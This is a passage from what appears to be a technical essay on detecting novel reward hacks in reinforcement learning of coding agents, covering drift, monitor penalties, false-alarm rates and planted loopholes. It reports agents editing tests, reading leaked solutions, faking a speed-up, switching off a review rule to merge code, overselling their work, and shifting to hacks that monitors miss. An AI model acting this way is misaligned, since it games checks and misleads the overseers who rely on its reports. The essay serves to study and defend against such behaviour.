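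In another test, both classes changed. The training emails came from 2005, with legitimate messages mostly from Enron, and the test emails came from 2007, with legitimate messages mostly from a university server. The methods misclassified 25.1% to 33.0% of the emails, compared with about 41% for ordinary PU learning and 0.6% for a classifier trained with current labels. A training run is closer to this case than to the digits test, because the same updates change both the policy's honest work and its hacks.

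### Limiting how honest work can change

The impossible case allows honest work to change in any way at all, but real changes may be more limited. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, ask when a learner can find a novel class while the known classes also change. Applied to reward hacking, their result needs two assumptions:

- Overlap: every kind of honest rollout that occurs now could also have occurred when the developer collected the clean set, though perhaps much less often.
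- Separability: some available detector separates hacks from honest work without error.

With unlimited data, these assumptions are enough. Honest strategies can become far more common, but they can't appear where honest work never occurred before, so anything in the pool that appears there must be a hack.

Chaudhari and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that the developer knows of a region containing no hacks, called an anchor set. An anchor set determines the share of hacks if the honest distribution is fixed. If honest work can shift, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than chance from an anchor set, even when a perfect detector exists. In the example, suppose the developer knows that ordinary edits are never hacks but not how common they now are in honest work. Ordinary edits could make up anything from 87.4% to 100% of honest work, so the share of hacks could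 be anything from 0% to 12.6%.

Real data are limited, so the training method matters. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the clean set from the pool can learn to recognise the drift instead of the hacks. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that expands into a region where familiar kinds of product sell in different proportions. The old catalogue is no longer a fair sample of the familiar products, which violates SCAR, and a classifier may flag familiar products because they have become more common.

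Their alternative makes the detector flag as little of the clean set as possible while still flagging at least a chosen share of the pool. The developer tries several values for that share and, among the detectors that flag less than, say, 1% of held-out clean rollouts, keeps the one that flags the most of the pool. The detector is then less likely to flag an honest strategy merely because it has become more common, since doing so would also flag clean rollouts. CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, extends this rule to large neural networks.

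Their main theorem compares the two approaches in a simplified setting. Old honest rollouts have mean μ, current honest rollouts have mean −μ, and hacks have mean −η, all with Gaussian noise. The length of μ is the size of the drift, and the length of η is the strength of the hack's signal. Both detectors score a rollout as *w* · *x* and use the smallest weights that satisfy their constraints:

| Detector | Score on every clean rollout | Score on every pool rollout |
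|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | −1 or lower | 1 or higher |
| Constrained rule | 0 or lower | 1 or higher |

Under the theorem's conditions, the ordinary classifier has an AUROC below 0.5 with high probability, so it ranks current honest work above hacks more often than not. The constrained rule has an AUROC above 0.9. Both are trained on the same data and differ only in that the constrained rule doesn't have to push clean rollouts as far from the pool.

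### Whether coding agents meet the conditions

Overlap is plausible for small changes. It holds in the three-behaviour example because the old policy already read history in 1% of honest rollouts. It fails when the policy learns an honest strategy it never used before, such as writing its own debugging tool. Neither the clean set nor the pool shows whether such a strategy is a clever solution or a hack.

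Separability fails in the example because honest rollouts and hacks both include history reading. With a tolerance slightly above 1%, the constrained rule would flag all history reading, but if hacks make up 0.7% of the pool, only about 10% of the flagged rollouts would be hacks. A fuller description of each rollout could restore separability by distinguishing one that prints a later commit and submits the same lines from one that reads the log and writes its own patch. But if hacks include fixes that a model remembers from its training data, the record may contain nothing that separates them from honest solutions.

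The theorem needs much more than these two assumptions. The hack's signal must be above a minimum but much weaker than the drift, the drift must not be too large, and there must be far more features than rollouts. If *N* is the number of rollouts in the pool and *m* is the number of hacks among them, three of the conditions are:

|η| ≥ 16/√*N*, |μ| ≤ ½√(*N* − *m*), |η|/|μ| ≤ 1 / [8(1 + √(*Nm*))]

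The first two conditions imply that |η|/|μ| is greater than 32/*N*. Combining this with the third gives *N* > 65,536 *m*, so the pool must contain more than 65,536 rollouts for every hack. The theorem also requires the clean set to be at least as large as the pool, which would mean verifying more than 65,000 honest rollouts. Developers are unlikely to do that by hand, and a hack that training rewards would soon be more common than one rollout in 65,536. The theorem proves that an ordinary classifier can fail badly where the constrained rule succeeds, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will succeed on a realistic pool.

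In experiments, CoLOR helped more on photos than on product reviews. In one photo experiment, the known classes were indoor scenes whose subtypes changed in frequency, and the novel class was an outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the new photos. The drift lowered the ordinary classifier's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.91 and a standard PU method's from 1.00 to 0.76, while CoLOR's fell only to 0.98. The product reviews are closer to rollouts because they are text. There the known categories changed in sentiment, the novel class was a new kind of product, and CoLOR reached 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the standard method.

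### How much changes inside the model

Activations might change less than behaviour, which would favour probes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, whether or not the model had access to a hack during training. This suggests a probe's direction can stay valid throughout a run.

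The weight updates were less stable in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which compared their main direction at checkpoints 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with it. The two findings are compatible, because a model can use the same internal concepts while learning to act differently. Low similarity between updates could also be a warning sign that needs no labelled rollouts, but comparing one clean run with one hacking run can't show how often it would occur in honest training.

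A probe's recall can fall even when its direction stays stable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a probe for invented facts in a biography task caught 68% of the positives in its training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. The first figure came from outside data, so the drop reflects the change of source as well as any change during training. A developer who relied on the first figure would still have greatly overestimated how many hacks the probe was catching.

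### Penalties change which hacks appear

Penalising flagged hacks can also cause the shift, by pushing the policy towards unflagged ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* measured this effect in Countdown-Code, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and a test function, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can hack by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that it used each number exactly once, or changing the problem to an easier one.

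The researchers deliberately designed the monitor to catch every test that always passes and no other hack. Without a penalty, Qwen3-8B learned to use such tests in most rollouts. With a penalty, it stopped using them and instead removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

A developer would see the flagged hacks disappear and could easily conclude that the penalty had worked. The researchers simulated such a developer by choosing the model with the highest visible reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. With their own method excluded, the highest-scoring model was one trained with the penalty, and it hacked in 28% of rollouts.

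Dropping flagged rollouts from training, instead of penalising them, doesn't stop training from favouring hacks the monitor misses. In six small environments, both methods produced policies that hacked almost entirely in undetected ways. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, but the monitor didn't recognise "indeed". Penalising flagged answers produced a policy that consistently used "indeed".

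The researchers chose environments where penalties fail, so these results show that penalties can fail but don't measure how often they do. The penalty in *hacktrace* greatly reduced cheating, but its detector had learned from the same kinds of hack that the policy could use.

### Random errors and blind spots

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* explains why a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in the coding environment where a solution can replace the grader's test function, with ten random seeds per setting. When they penalised rollouts flagged by a probe trained on outside data or by an LLM judge with a general description of hacking, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that made errors at random, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as the real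 monitors or better, although the real ones were at least as accurate before training.

A successful rollout earns a reward of 3.5, and a hack that the monitor penalises earns only 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks at random, hacking earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns more, about 1.25 on average, including penalties from false alarms. But a kind of hack that the monitor always misses earns 3.5 every time. A monitor with 90% overall recall could miss hacks at random or miss every hack of one kind, and a novel hack is more likely to be a kind it always misses. Policies trained against a monitor can also learn to make their hacks harder for it to detect.

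A probe trained on examples of the actual hack was far more effective. The examples came from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to replace the test function. Penalties based on this probe prevented hacking in every repeat of those three runs and suppressed it in seven new runs.

The same team found a similar result in an earlier comparison of training interventions. Penalties from a probe reduced successful hacks to a handful of rollouts per run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the model hacked heavily in one of three runs. The probe had also been trained on responses from models that had already learned to hack through reinforcement learning, including examples of the same loophole. Its success is good evidence for using examples from a first run to protect a second, but provides little evidence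 about hacks that appear for the first time.

The later study also found that easier problems reduced hacking, because the policy earned more of its reward honestly. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set. A developer can therefore use easier problems to reduce hacking without knowing what the hack is, and the delay gives them more time to collect honest rollouts.

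### Using an incomplete monitor without changing the reward

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes another use for a monitor that misses some hacks. Its method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), adds two sets of new neurons to every layer of the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. One set is for behaviour the developer wants to keep, and the other, the forget set, is for behaviour the developer wants to remove. Rollouts that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the forget set. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

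The monitor never changes the reward, so it doesn't push the policy to switch from flagged hacks to unflagged ones. In Countdown-Code, the model kept using tests that always pass, in up to 38% of rollouts, and the unflagged types of hack did not emerge. Deleting the forget set then removed almost all the hacking.

| Model | Rollouts with hacks | Problems solved when hacking is impossible |
|---|---|---|
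| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| After GRAFT | 1.6% | 79.2% |

With the same two sets of neurons but without this routing, about 22% of rollouts still contained hacks, so the separation matters. The researchers suggest that a policy which already earns full reward from a flagged hack gains little by finding another. The forget set may also learn something that different hacks share. Before deletion, the trained model wrote the expected answers into its code in 30.8% of rollouts on a separate coding task, compared with 8.8% for the original model, although Countdown-Code gives no chance to practise that hack.

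GRAFT needs the monitor to catch enough hacks, and the right ones. In the small environments, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did even when the monitor caught only 10% of the detectable hacks, but it often did worse on the intended task. In an addition task, swapping which words the monitor could detect raised the hack rate after GRAFT to about 60%. A developer who doesn't know which hacks the monitor misses can't predict which result to expect.

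The method also trains the retain set alone in a separate "anchor" environment that offers no hacks. Omitting this step made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments. A hack-free environment may be hard to obtain, and the researchers suggest looking for one among easier tasks, where checking is simpler.

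A developer facing a novel hack can use GRAFT to reduce the damage without first solving the detection problem, but GRAFT doesn't show whether the deployed model still hacks. In Countdown-Code, the researchers could count the remaining hacks because they knew all three tricks. A developer who doesn't know the hack would still need a detector to do this, and a current clean set to calibrate the detector.

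### Refreshing the clean set

The direct remedy for drift is to verify new honest rollouts as training proceeds. In the example, estimating the minimum share of hacks to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,200 verified honest rollouts, even if the pool is so large that its own shares have no sampling error. At ten minutes per rollout, each refresh takes about 870 hours. Even then, the developer couldn't distinguish a minimum of 0.7% from zero.

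A smaller check can show when a full refresh is worthwhile. Among 200 honest rollouts, the developer would expect two cases of history reading if nothing had changed and nine after the drift. Refreshing whenever there are six or more cases would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and catch this drift almost nine times in ten. The check would take about 33 hours, but it covers only behaviours the developer has thought to count.

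A developer can safely reweight the old clean set to match the new pool on features that hacking doesn't affect, such as the mix of tasks. This corrects for a change in the tasks but not for a new way of solving them. Matching the behaviours themselves fails, because giving each old case of history reading a weight of 4.95 removes the excess in the new pool, along with any evidence of copied fixes.

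Another option is to run the current policy in an environment where hacking is impossible and use its successful rollouts as the new clean set. Countdown-Code has a version like this, where the model can't supply its own test. This captures current honest strategies without anyone having to review every rollout by hand. But the developer has to know that the environment has no loopholes, including undiscovered ones, and the policy may behave differently there. Gui found that models searched for leaked fixes even when none existed, so some "clean" rollouts could contain the search that usually precedes a hack.

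Refreshing the clean set late is also risky, because once a novel hack is common, reviewers who don't recognise it will add it to the set and make the estimated minimum too low. Careless verification does little harm before reinforcement learning, when a policy may hardly hack at all. A developer can therefore keep the early set and compare each new one with it. If history reading has risen, reviewers should examine those rollouts closely before accepting the rise as a change in honest work.

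## How the rarity of hacks determines the number of false alarms

Even a detector that recognises new hacks and keeps up with a changing policy can be hard to use, because most of its alarms may be false. A detector trained on made-up hacks or on honest work can flag a hack that occurs only once, but it also flags some honest rollouts. Since honest rollouts are usually far more common than hacks, these false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. Comparing groups of rollouts avoids some of the false alarms but requires the hack to recur. AUROC can't show whether a detector is usable, because it doesn't account for how common hacks are.

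### One detector at two rates of hacking

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest rollouts, and the developer runs it on 100,000 rollouts. If 1% of them are hacks, it catches 800 of the 1,000 hacks and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest rollouts. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real hacks, is 800/5,750, or about 14%. If 20% are hacks, it catches 16,000 and wrongly flags 4,000, so its precision is 80%.

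The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (recall / false-positive rate)

Here recall divided by the false-positive rate is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a hack by 16. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99. An alarm is more likely to be real than false only if hacks make up more than one rollout in 17.

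When hacks are rare, reducing false positives improves precision, the share of flagged cases that are hacks, much more than catching more hacks does. If 1% of cases are hacks, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 14% precision. Raising recall to 100% increases precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% increases it to 45%. Accuracy can also mislead. Two of the judges that Quan and colleagues tested were more than 93% accurate, but a detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate if 1% of cases were hacks.

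A precision of 14% can still be useful. A reviewer who reads the alarms in random order can expect to find the first hack at about the seventh alarm, compared with about the hundredth rollout without a detector. But that hack is unlikely to be a novel one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hacks are copied fixes and the detector catches only 20% of those. The 5,750 alarms then include ten copied fixes, and the reviewer can expect to read about 520 alarms before finding one, which takes about 87 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

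False alarms do less harm if the detector is used only to set a penalty during training. However common hacks are, an honest rollout has a 5% chance of a penalty and a hack has an 80% chance. Honest work is therefore still penalised less on average, but the penalty doesn't discourage a kind of hack that the detector always misses.

### What AUROC leaves out

The developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but AUROC doesn't show how much recall this costs. Suppose the scores of hacks and honest rollouts follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95. With 1% hacks among 100,000 rollouts, three possible thresholds give these results:

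| False-positive rate | Hacks caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 752 | 4,950 | 13% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 222 | 99 | 69% |

Another detector could rank 90% of hacks above every honest rollout and score the other 10% at random. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it catches about 900 hacks with a precision of 90%. The second detector looks far better, but the hacks it scores at random might be all the novel ones. A developer therefore needs recall at a strict threshold, reported separately for each kind of hack.

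Probes can achieve low false-positive rates when the hacks are familiar. In the *hacktrace* test where shortcuts fell to 0.9% of rollouts, the results imply that at least 62% of flagged rollouts contained shortcuts, but the probes had been trained on the same kinds of shortcut.

### What an alarm means when π is unknown

The developer can measure the false-positive rate on a clean set and count the alarms, but still needs π to work out precision:

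precision = 1 − (1 − π) × false-positive rate / share of rollouts flagged

Since a clean set and a pool determine only the minimum share of hacks, the same 5,750 alarms are compatible with very different situations.

| Share of hacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 80% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 4,500 | 22% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 2,250 | 3,500 | 39% | 7.5% |

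Reviewing a random sample of alarms can show which row is closest. A sample of 200 alarms should contain about 28 hacks in the first case and 43 in the second. But a reviewer who mistakes a copied fix for ordinary engineering will count a real alarm as false and underestimate precision.

π also changes during training. When a policy first finds a hack, the hack is rare and most alarms are false. By the time the policy relies on it, most alarms may be real, but training has already reinforced the behaviour. Alarms are therefore least reliable when an early warning would be most valuable.

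### Current rates and why they cannot be pooled

Published rates of cheating range from below 1% to above 60%. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the detector in the example worked equally well on every model, its precision would be 11% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 96% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

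Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Real coding sessions usually have no grader. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for two related behaviours in 8,600 sessions: monitor evasion, where the agent weakens the review of its work without permission, and overselling, where it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In one case of evasion, an agent switched off the rule that required a review, merged its code and switched the rule back on.

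A language-model judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. These low rates suggest that the judge rarely flags honest sessions as severe, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the severe cases it found in SWE-chat. The team had also tuned the judge to avoid false positives in severe cases, which may have made it miss more real ones.

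These rates depend heavily on whose sessions are in the sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* notes that one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade. Combining the two collections would give a severe evasion rate of about 1.1%, but that number depends mostly on how many sessions came from each collection.

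Cheating rates can also differ because they are calculated from different totals. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs on Cybench and in 3.4% of successful ones. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts. The base rate of cheating is therefore 15.4% for a detector that reads every attempt and 37.1% for one that reads only successful attempts.

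| Setting | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios, by model | Cheating, including some harmful shortcuts | All runs | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Public coding sessions | Severe monitor evasion | All sessions | 1.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks | Passing by cheating | Passing runs | 37.1% |
| The same cybersecurity tasks | Passing by cheating | All runs | 15.4% |

The rate of cheating can change a lot even within one setting. Strict instructions reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% in Kouremetis's audit, which would lower the example detector's precision from 89% to 60%. Vaid found that 33% of agents cheated when they started with an empty record of their teammates' work, and 94% did after seeing an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The example detector's alarms would be right 93% of the time for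 the first group and 25% of the time for the second. A developer therefore needs the rate for the current policy in the current environment, and sometimes for one part of that environment, rather than an average across settings.

### How good current detectors are

The main reference point from 2025 is MALT, METR's dataset of agent rollouts. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) at a 5% false-positive rate when they could read the agent's reasoning. In its account of its own evaluations, METR reports 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging.

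METR chose a false positive rate of 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, 1,000 honest rollouts produce 50 false alarms. A training run with 100,000 honest rollouts would produce 5,000, so the same team would need a much lower rate.

The monitor would look more precise on MALT than on a pool where hacks are rarer. MALT has 103 natural reward hacks and 1,014 confirmed benign rollouts, so a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5% give a precision of 64%. If 1% of rollouts were hacks, the same rates would give a precision of 15%. METR warns that MALT's label frequencies are not base rates, partly because its staff found hacks by looking for unusual scores and suspicious keywords.

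Raising the threshold may not be a practical way to reduce false alarms. METR asked the monitors for a score from 0 to 10, but they rarely gave scores between those two extremes, which left few useful thresholds. Lowering the threshold doesn't help when a monitor confidently misses a hack. For example, one agent slowed the clock that the scorer used, which made its code appear a thousand times faster, and the monitor o4-mini gave the rollout a score of 0.

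Newer detectors do better on the same data. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

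OpenTools' November 2026 news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* appears to describe the same study. It gives GPT-5's recall on reward hacking as 98% and mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, precision would be 40% if hacks made up about 3.3% of rollouts. If they made up 1%, precision would be 17%, only slightly higher than with METR's 2025 monitor.

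Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion is less secure when hacks are rare. A developer can estimate their share from the number of alarms:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%. If the true false-positive rate is 5.5%, the estimate falls to 0.3%, and if it is 4.5%, the estimate rises to 1.7%. With 1,000 clean rollouts, the margin of error on the false-positive rate is about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.75-point difference used to calculate the estimate. The estimate works much better if hacks are common or false positives are very rare.

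### Setting a threshold from honest work alone

A developer with no examples of the novel hack can still control the false-positive rate by setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores of held-out clean rollouts.

Conformal p-values make this exact for a limited number of rollouts. If the developer has *n* held-out clean rollouts, the p-value of a new rollout *x* is:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of clean rollouts scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

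The developer flags the rollout if *p*(*x*) is at most some level α. With 999 clean rollouts and α = 1%, a rollout is flagged if no more than nine clean ones score at least as high. If the new rollout is honest and comes from the same distribution as the clean set, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. This limit on false alarms holds for any detector, however poor, but it does not guarantee any level of recall.

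The guarantee also holds only on average over possible clean sets. With 999 clean rollouts, the false-positive rate of a particular threshold will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 500 to 1,700 false alarms in 100,000 honest rollouts. The smallest possible p-value with *n* clean rollouts is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 clean rollouts, and in practice several times as many for the rate to be stable.

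A p-value of 1% means that about 1% of honest rollouts look at least as suspicious as this one, not that the rollout has a 99% chance of being a hack. If 1% of rollouts are hacks and the detector catches 80% of them, more than half of the alarms at this threshold would be false.

The developer can instead limit the share of alarms that are false by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which does not require a value for π. If all *N* rollouts in the pool were honest, about *N* × *t* of them would have a p-value of at most *t*. The procedure divides this number by the number of rollouts that actually have such a p-value, and uses the highest *t* at which the ratio is no more than the chosen limit, such as 20%. If no *t* meets the limit, it flags nothing.

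Higher precision still means lower recall. With the two-bell-curve detector, a hack rate of 1% and a limit of 20%, the procedure would catch only about 15% of the hacks. It would also need at least 2,700 clean rollouts to produce small enough p-values.

### What shift does to the guarantee

Both guarantees require current honest work to resemble the clean set. If the two distributions differ by *d*, the false-positive rate can rise to:

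false-positive rate ≤ α + *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, which for a list of behaviours is half the sum of the absolute differences between their old and new shares. In the earlier example of drift, the distance is ½ × (4% + 0.5% + 3.5%) = 4%. A rule that flags history reading had a false-positive rate of 1% before the drift, so the bound after it is 1% + 4% = 5%. The actual rate after the drift is 4.5%.

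The same drift matters more at a stricter threshold. With α at 0.1%, a distance of 4% can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 41 times what the developer intended.

Drift can also make false alarms look like real ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 rollouts are hacks and 80% of those read the history. Before the drift, 1,790 rollouts read it, and about 1,000 would be expected to do so by chance, based on the old clean set. The estimated share of false alarms is therefore 56%, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a limit of 20% flags nothing. After the drift, 5,255 rollouts read it but the estimate is still 1,000, so the estimated share falls to 19% and the procedure flags them all. The developer would expect about 80% of these alarms to be real, but only 15% are.

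Reweighting the clean set to match a new mix of tasks also corrects the p-values. For example, if hard tasks rise from 20% to 50% of the mix, each clean rollout on a hard task gets a weight of 2.5 and each one on an easy task gets a weight of 0.625.

Hacks in the clean set cause the opposite problem. If 20 of the 999 clean rollouts are copied fixes that reviewers missed, and they have the highest scores, a level of 1% puts the threshold in the middle of those 20 scores. False alarms almost disappear, but the detector misses about half of the copied fixes.

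### Ranking the alarms after they arrive

Another option is to keep the detector and sort its alarms. Yan and colleagues did this with PU learning for monitors that flag unsafe behaviour by agents. Their work shows how a clean set performs on a pool that a monitor has already filtered, though it does not cover reward hacks.

Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors' scores did not separate false alarms from real ones, so no threshold could remove the false alarms without losing real ones. In each setting, the researchers had 40 trajectories that had been verified as safe and had not caused an alarm, plus a pool of unlabelled alarms. They used the safe trajectories as the labelled class and tried to rank the false alarms first for review.

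The safe examples did not represent the false alarms, because the monitor had accepted every safe example and rejected every false alarm. For a reward-hack detector, the accepted examples might be honest agents that never opened the commit history, while the false alarms are honest agents that did. The detector's own selection therefore violates SCAR, and ordinary PU learning would repeat the detector's mistakes by treating honest agents that read the history as hackers.

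To reduce the mismatch, Yan and colleagues first train a classifier to tell the safe examples from the alarms. They then move each safe example's representation towards the boundary between the two, which approximates a safe trajectory that the monitor would only just flag. If **λ** is their trust in this move, the example's score becomes:

score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × score at the boundary

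They also give less weight to alarms that look potentially safe, so that training doesn't classify them too firmly as unsafe. Finally, they combine the rankings of several models and adjust the result using similarities among the alarms.

The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more false alarms are near the top of the list. It averaged 0.6444 over the four settings, compared with 0.5917 for the best existing PU method and roughly 0.47 for a random order. A reviewer who checked only 5% of the 510 alarms would find an average of 22.67 false alarms among 27, compared with 17.00 using the best existing method, an improvement of 33.3%. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the number found by reviewing 5% rose from 66 to 94.

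The ranking was much weaker further down the list. Its average AUROC was 0.617, so it put a real hack and a false alarm in the right order about 62% of the time. A small language model that rechecked the flagged trajectories reached an AUROC of 0.572, which suggests that a second opinion may struggle with the same cases.

A developer looking for reward hacks would usually want to review the real alarms first. If only 1% of rollouts are hacks, 86% of the example detector's alarms are false, so false alarms are easy to find. Reversing the list would put the likely hacks at the top, but Yan and colleagues measured review budgets only with the likely false alarms at the top.

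## How to count the hacks a detector misses

A developer can measure false alarms by running a detector on verified honest work, but has no comparable way to count the novel hacks the detector misses. Its recall on made-up hacks may differ from its recall on novel ones, and an estimate from unlabelled rollouts depends on the share of rollouts that contain hacks, which is unknown.

Missed hacks also mislead developers about a model's ability, because an undetected cheat looks like a solved task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

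### Why labelled hacks give the wrong recall

Labelled hacks over-represent the kinds that people notice easily, which can inflate estimates of recall. Suppose a pool contains 800 test edits and 200 copied fixes, and a detector catches 95% of the test edits but only 10% of the copied fixes. Its true recall is (760 + 20)/1,000 = 78%. If reviewers have labelled 400 of the test edits and only 10 of the copied fixes, the detector catches 381 of the 410 labelled hacks, for an estimated recall of 93%.

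The most direct way to estimate how many hacks a detector misses is to read a random sample of the rollouts it did not flag. In the earlier example of 100,000 rollouts, the detector missed 200 hacks among 94,250 unflagged rollouts, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of these can expect to find about two. If the reviewer finds none, up to 0.3% of the unflagged rollouts, or about 280, could still be hacks, at 95% confidence. Since the detector caught 800 hacks, its recall would then be at least 74%. Reading the sample takes about 167 hours at ten minutes per rollout, and the estimate is useful only if the reviewer can recognise the hack.

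Using several detectors together doesn't fully solve this. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld reviewed the proprietary agents' solutions in EvilGenie by hand if any of five LLM judges, hidden tests or a check for edited test files flagged them. They spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were honest. By this count GPT-5 missed no hacks on problems with unambiguous tests, but a hack that escaped every method would not have counted as a miss.

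Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Loopholes that log their own use

A developer can avoid the problem of unknown hacks by planting loopholes in the environment. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) proposed designing these loopholes so that a program can check whether the agent used them. They started with text-based games, where opening a hidden solution file counted as a hack.

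*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the idea to 89 command-line tasks. To simulate an accidental leak, a script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called `admin/` inside the agent's workspace. File watchers log every read or write of the planted files, so nobody has to judge from the rollout whether the agent opened them.

Five agents attempted every task with no warning and with each of four increasingly detailed warnings. The general warning said only that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

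| Model | No warning | General warning | Told of an information leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

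The general warning is the most relevant to novel hacks because it names no exploit. It cut the hacking rate roughly in half for four agents. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase could be due to chance. A developer who tested only the most specific warning would conclude that Claude Opus 5 had stopped hacking, but its rate was still 17.4% with a warning that didn't anticipate the exploit.

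Even a specific prohibition can leave a loophole. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the contents of `admin/` might still allow it to run the scripts there.

Roth and colleagues measured the agents, not detectors, but they released the rollouts, and in 359 of them an agent accessed the planted files. A developer could run a detector on those 359 and count how many it flags. The developer should first remove or vary the folder's name, since a detector could otherwise succeed by searching for the word "admin". The remaining rollouts can't serve as a clean set because they may contain other kinds of hack, which the watchers don't record.

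For the same reason, the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking. They are lower bounds only if every access counts as a hack, which is debatable. The README in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. An agent that searches its whole workspace for a word could also open the files by accident.

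### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

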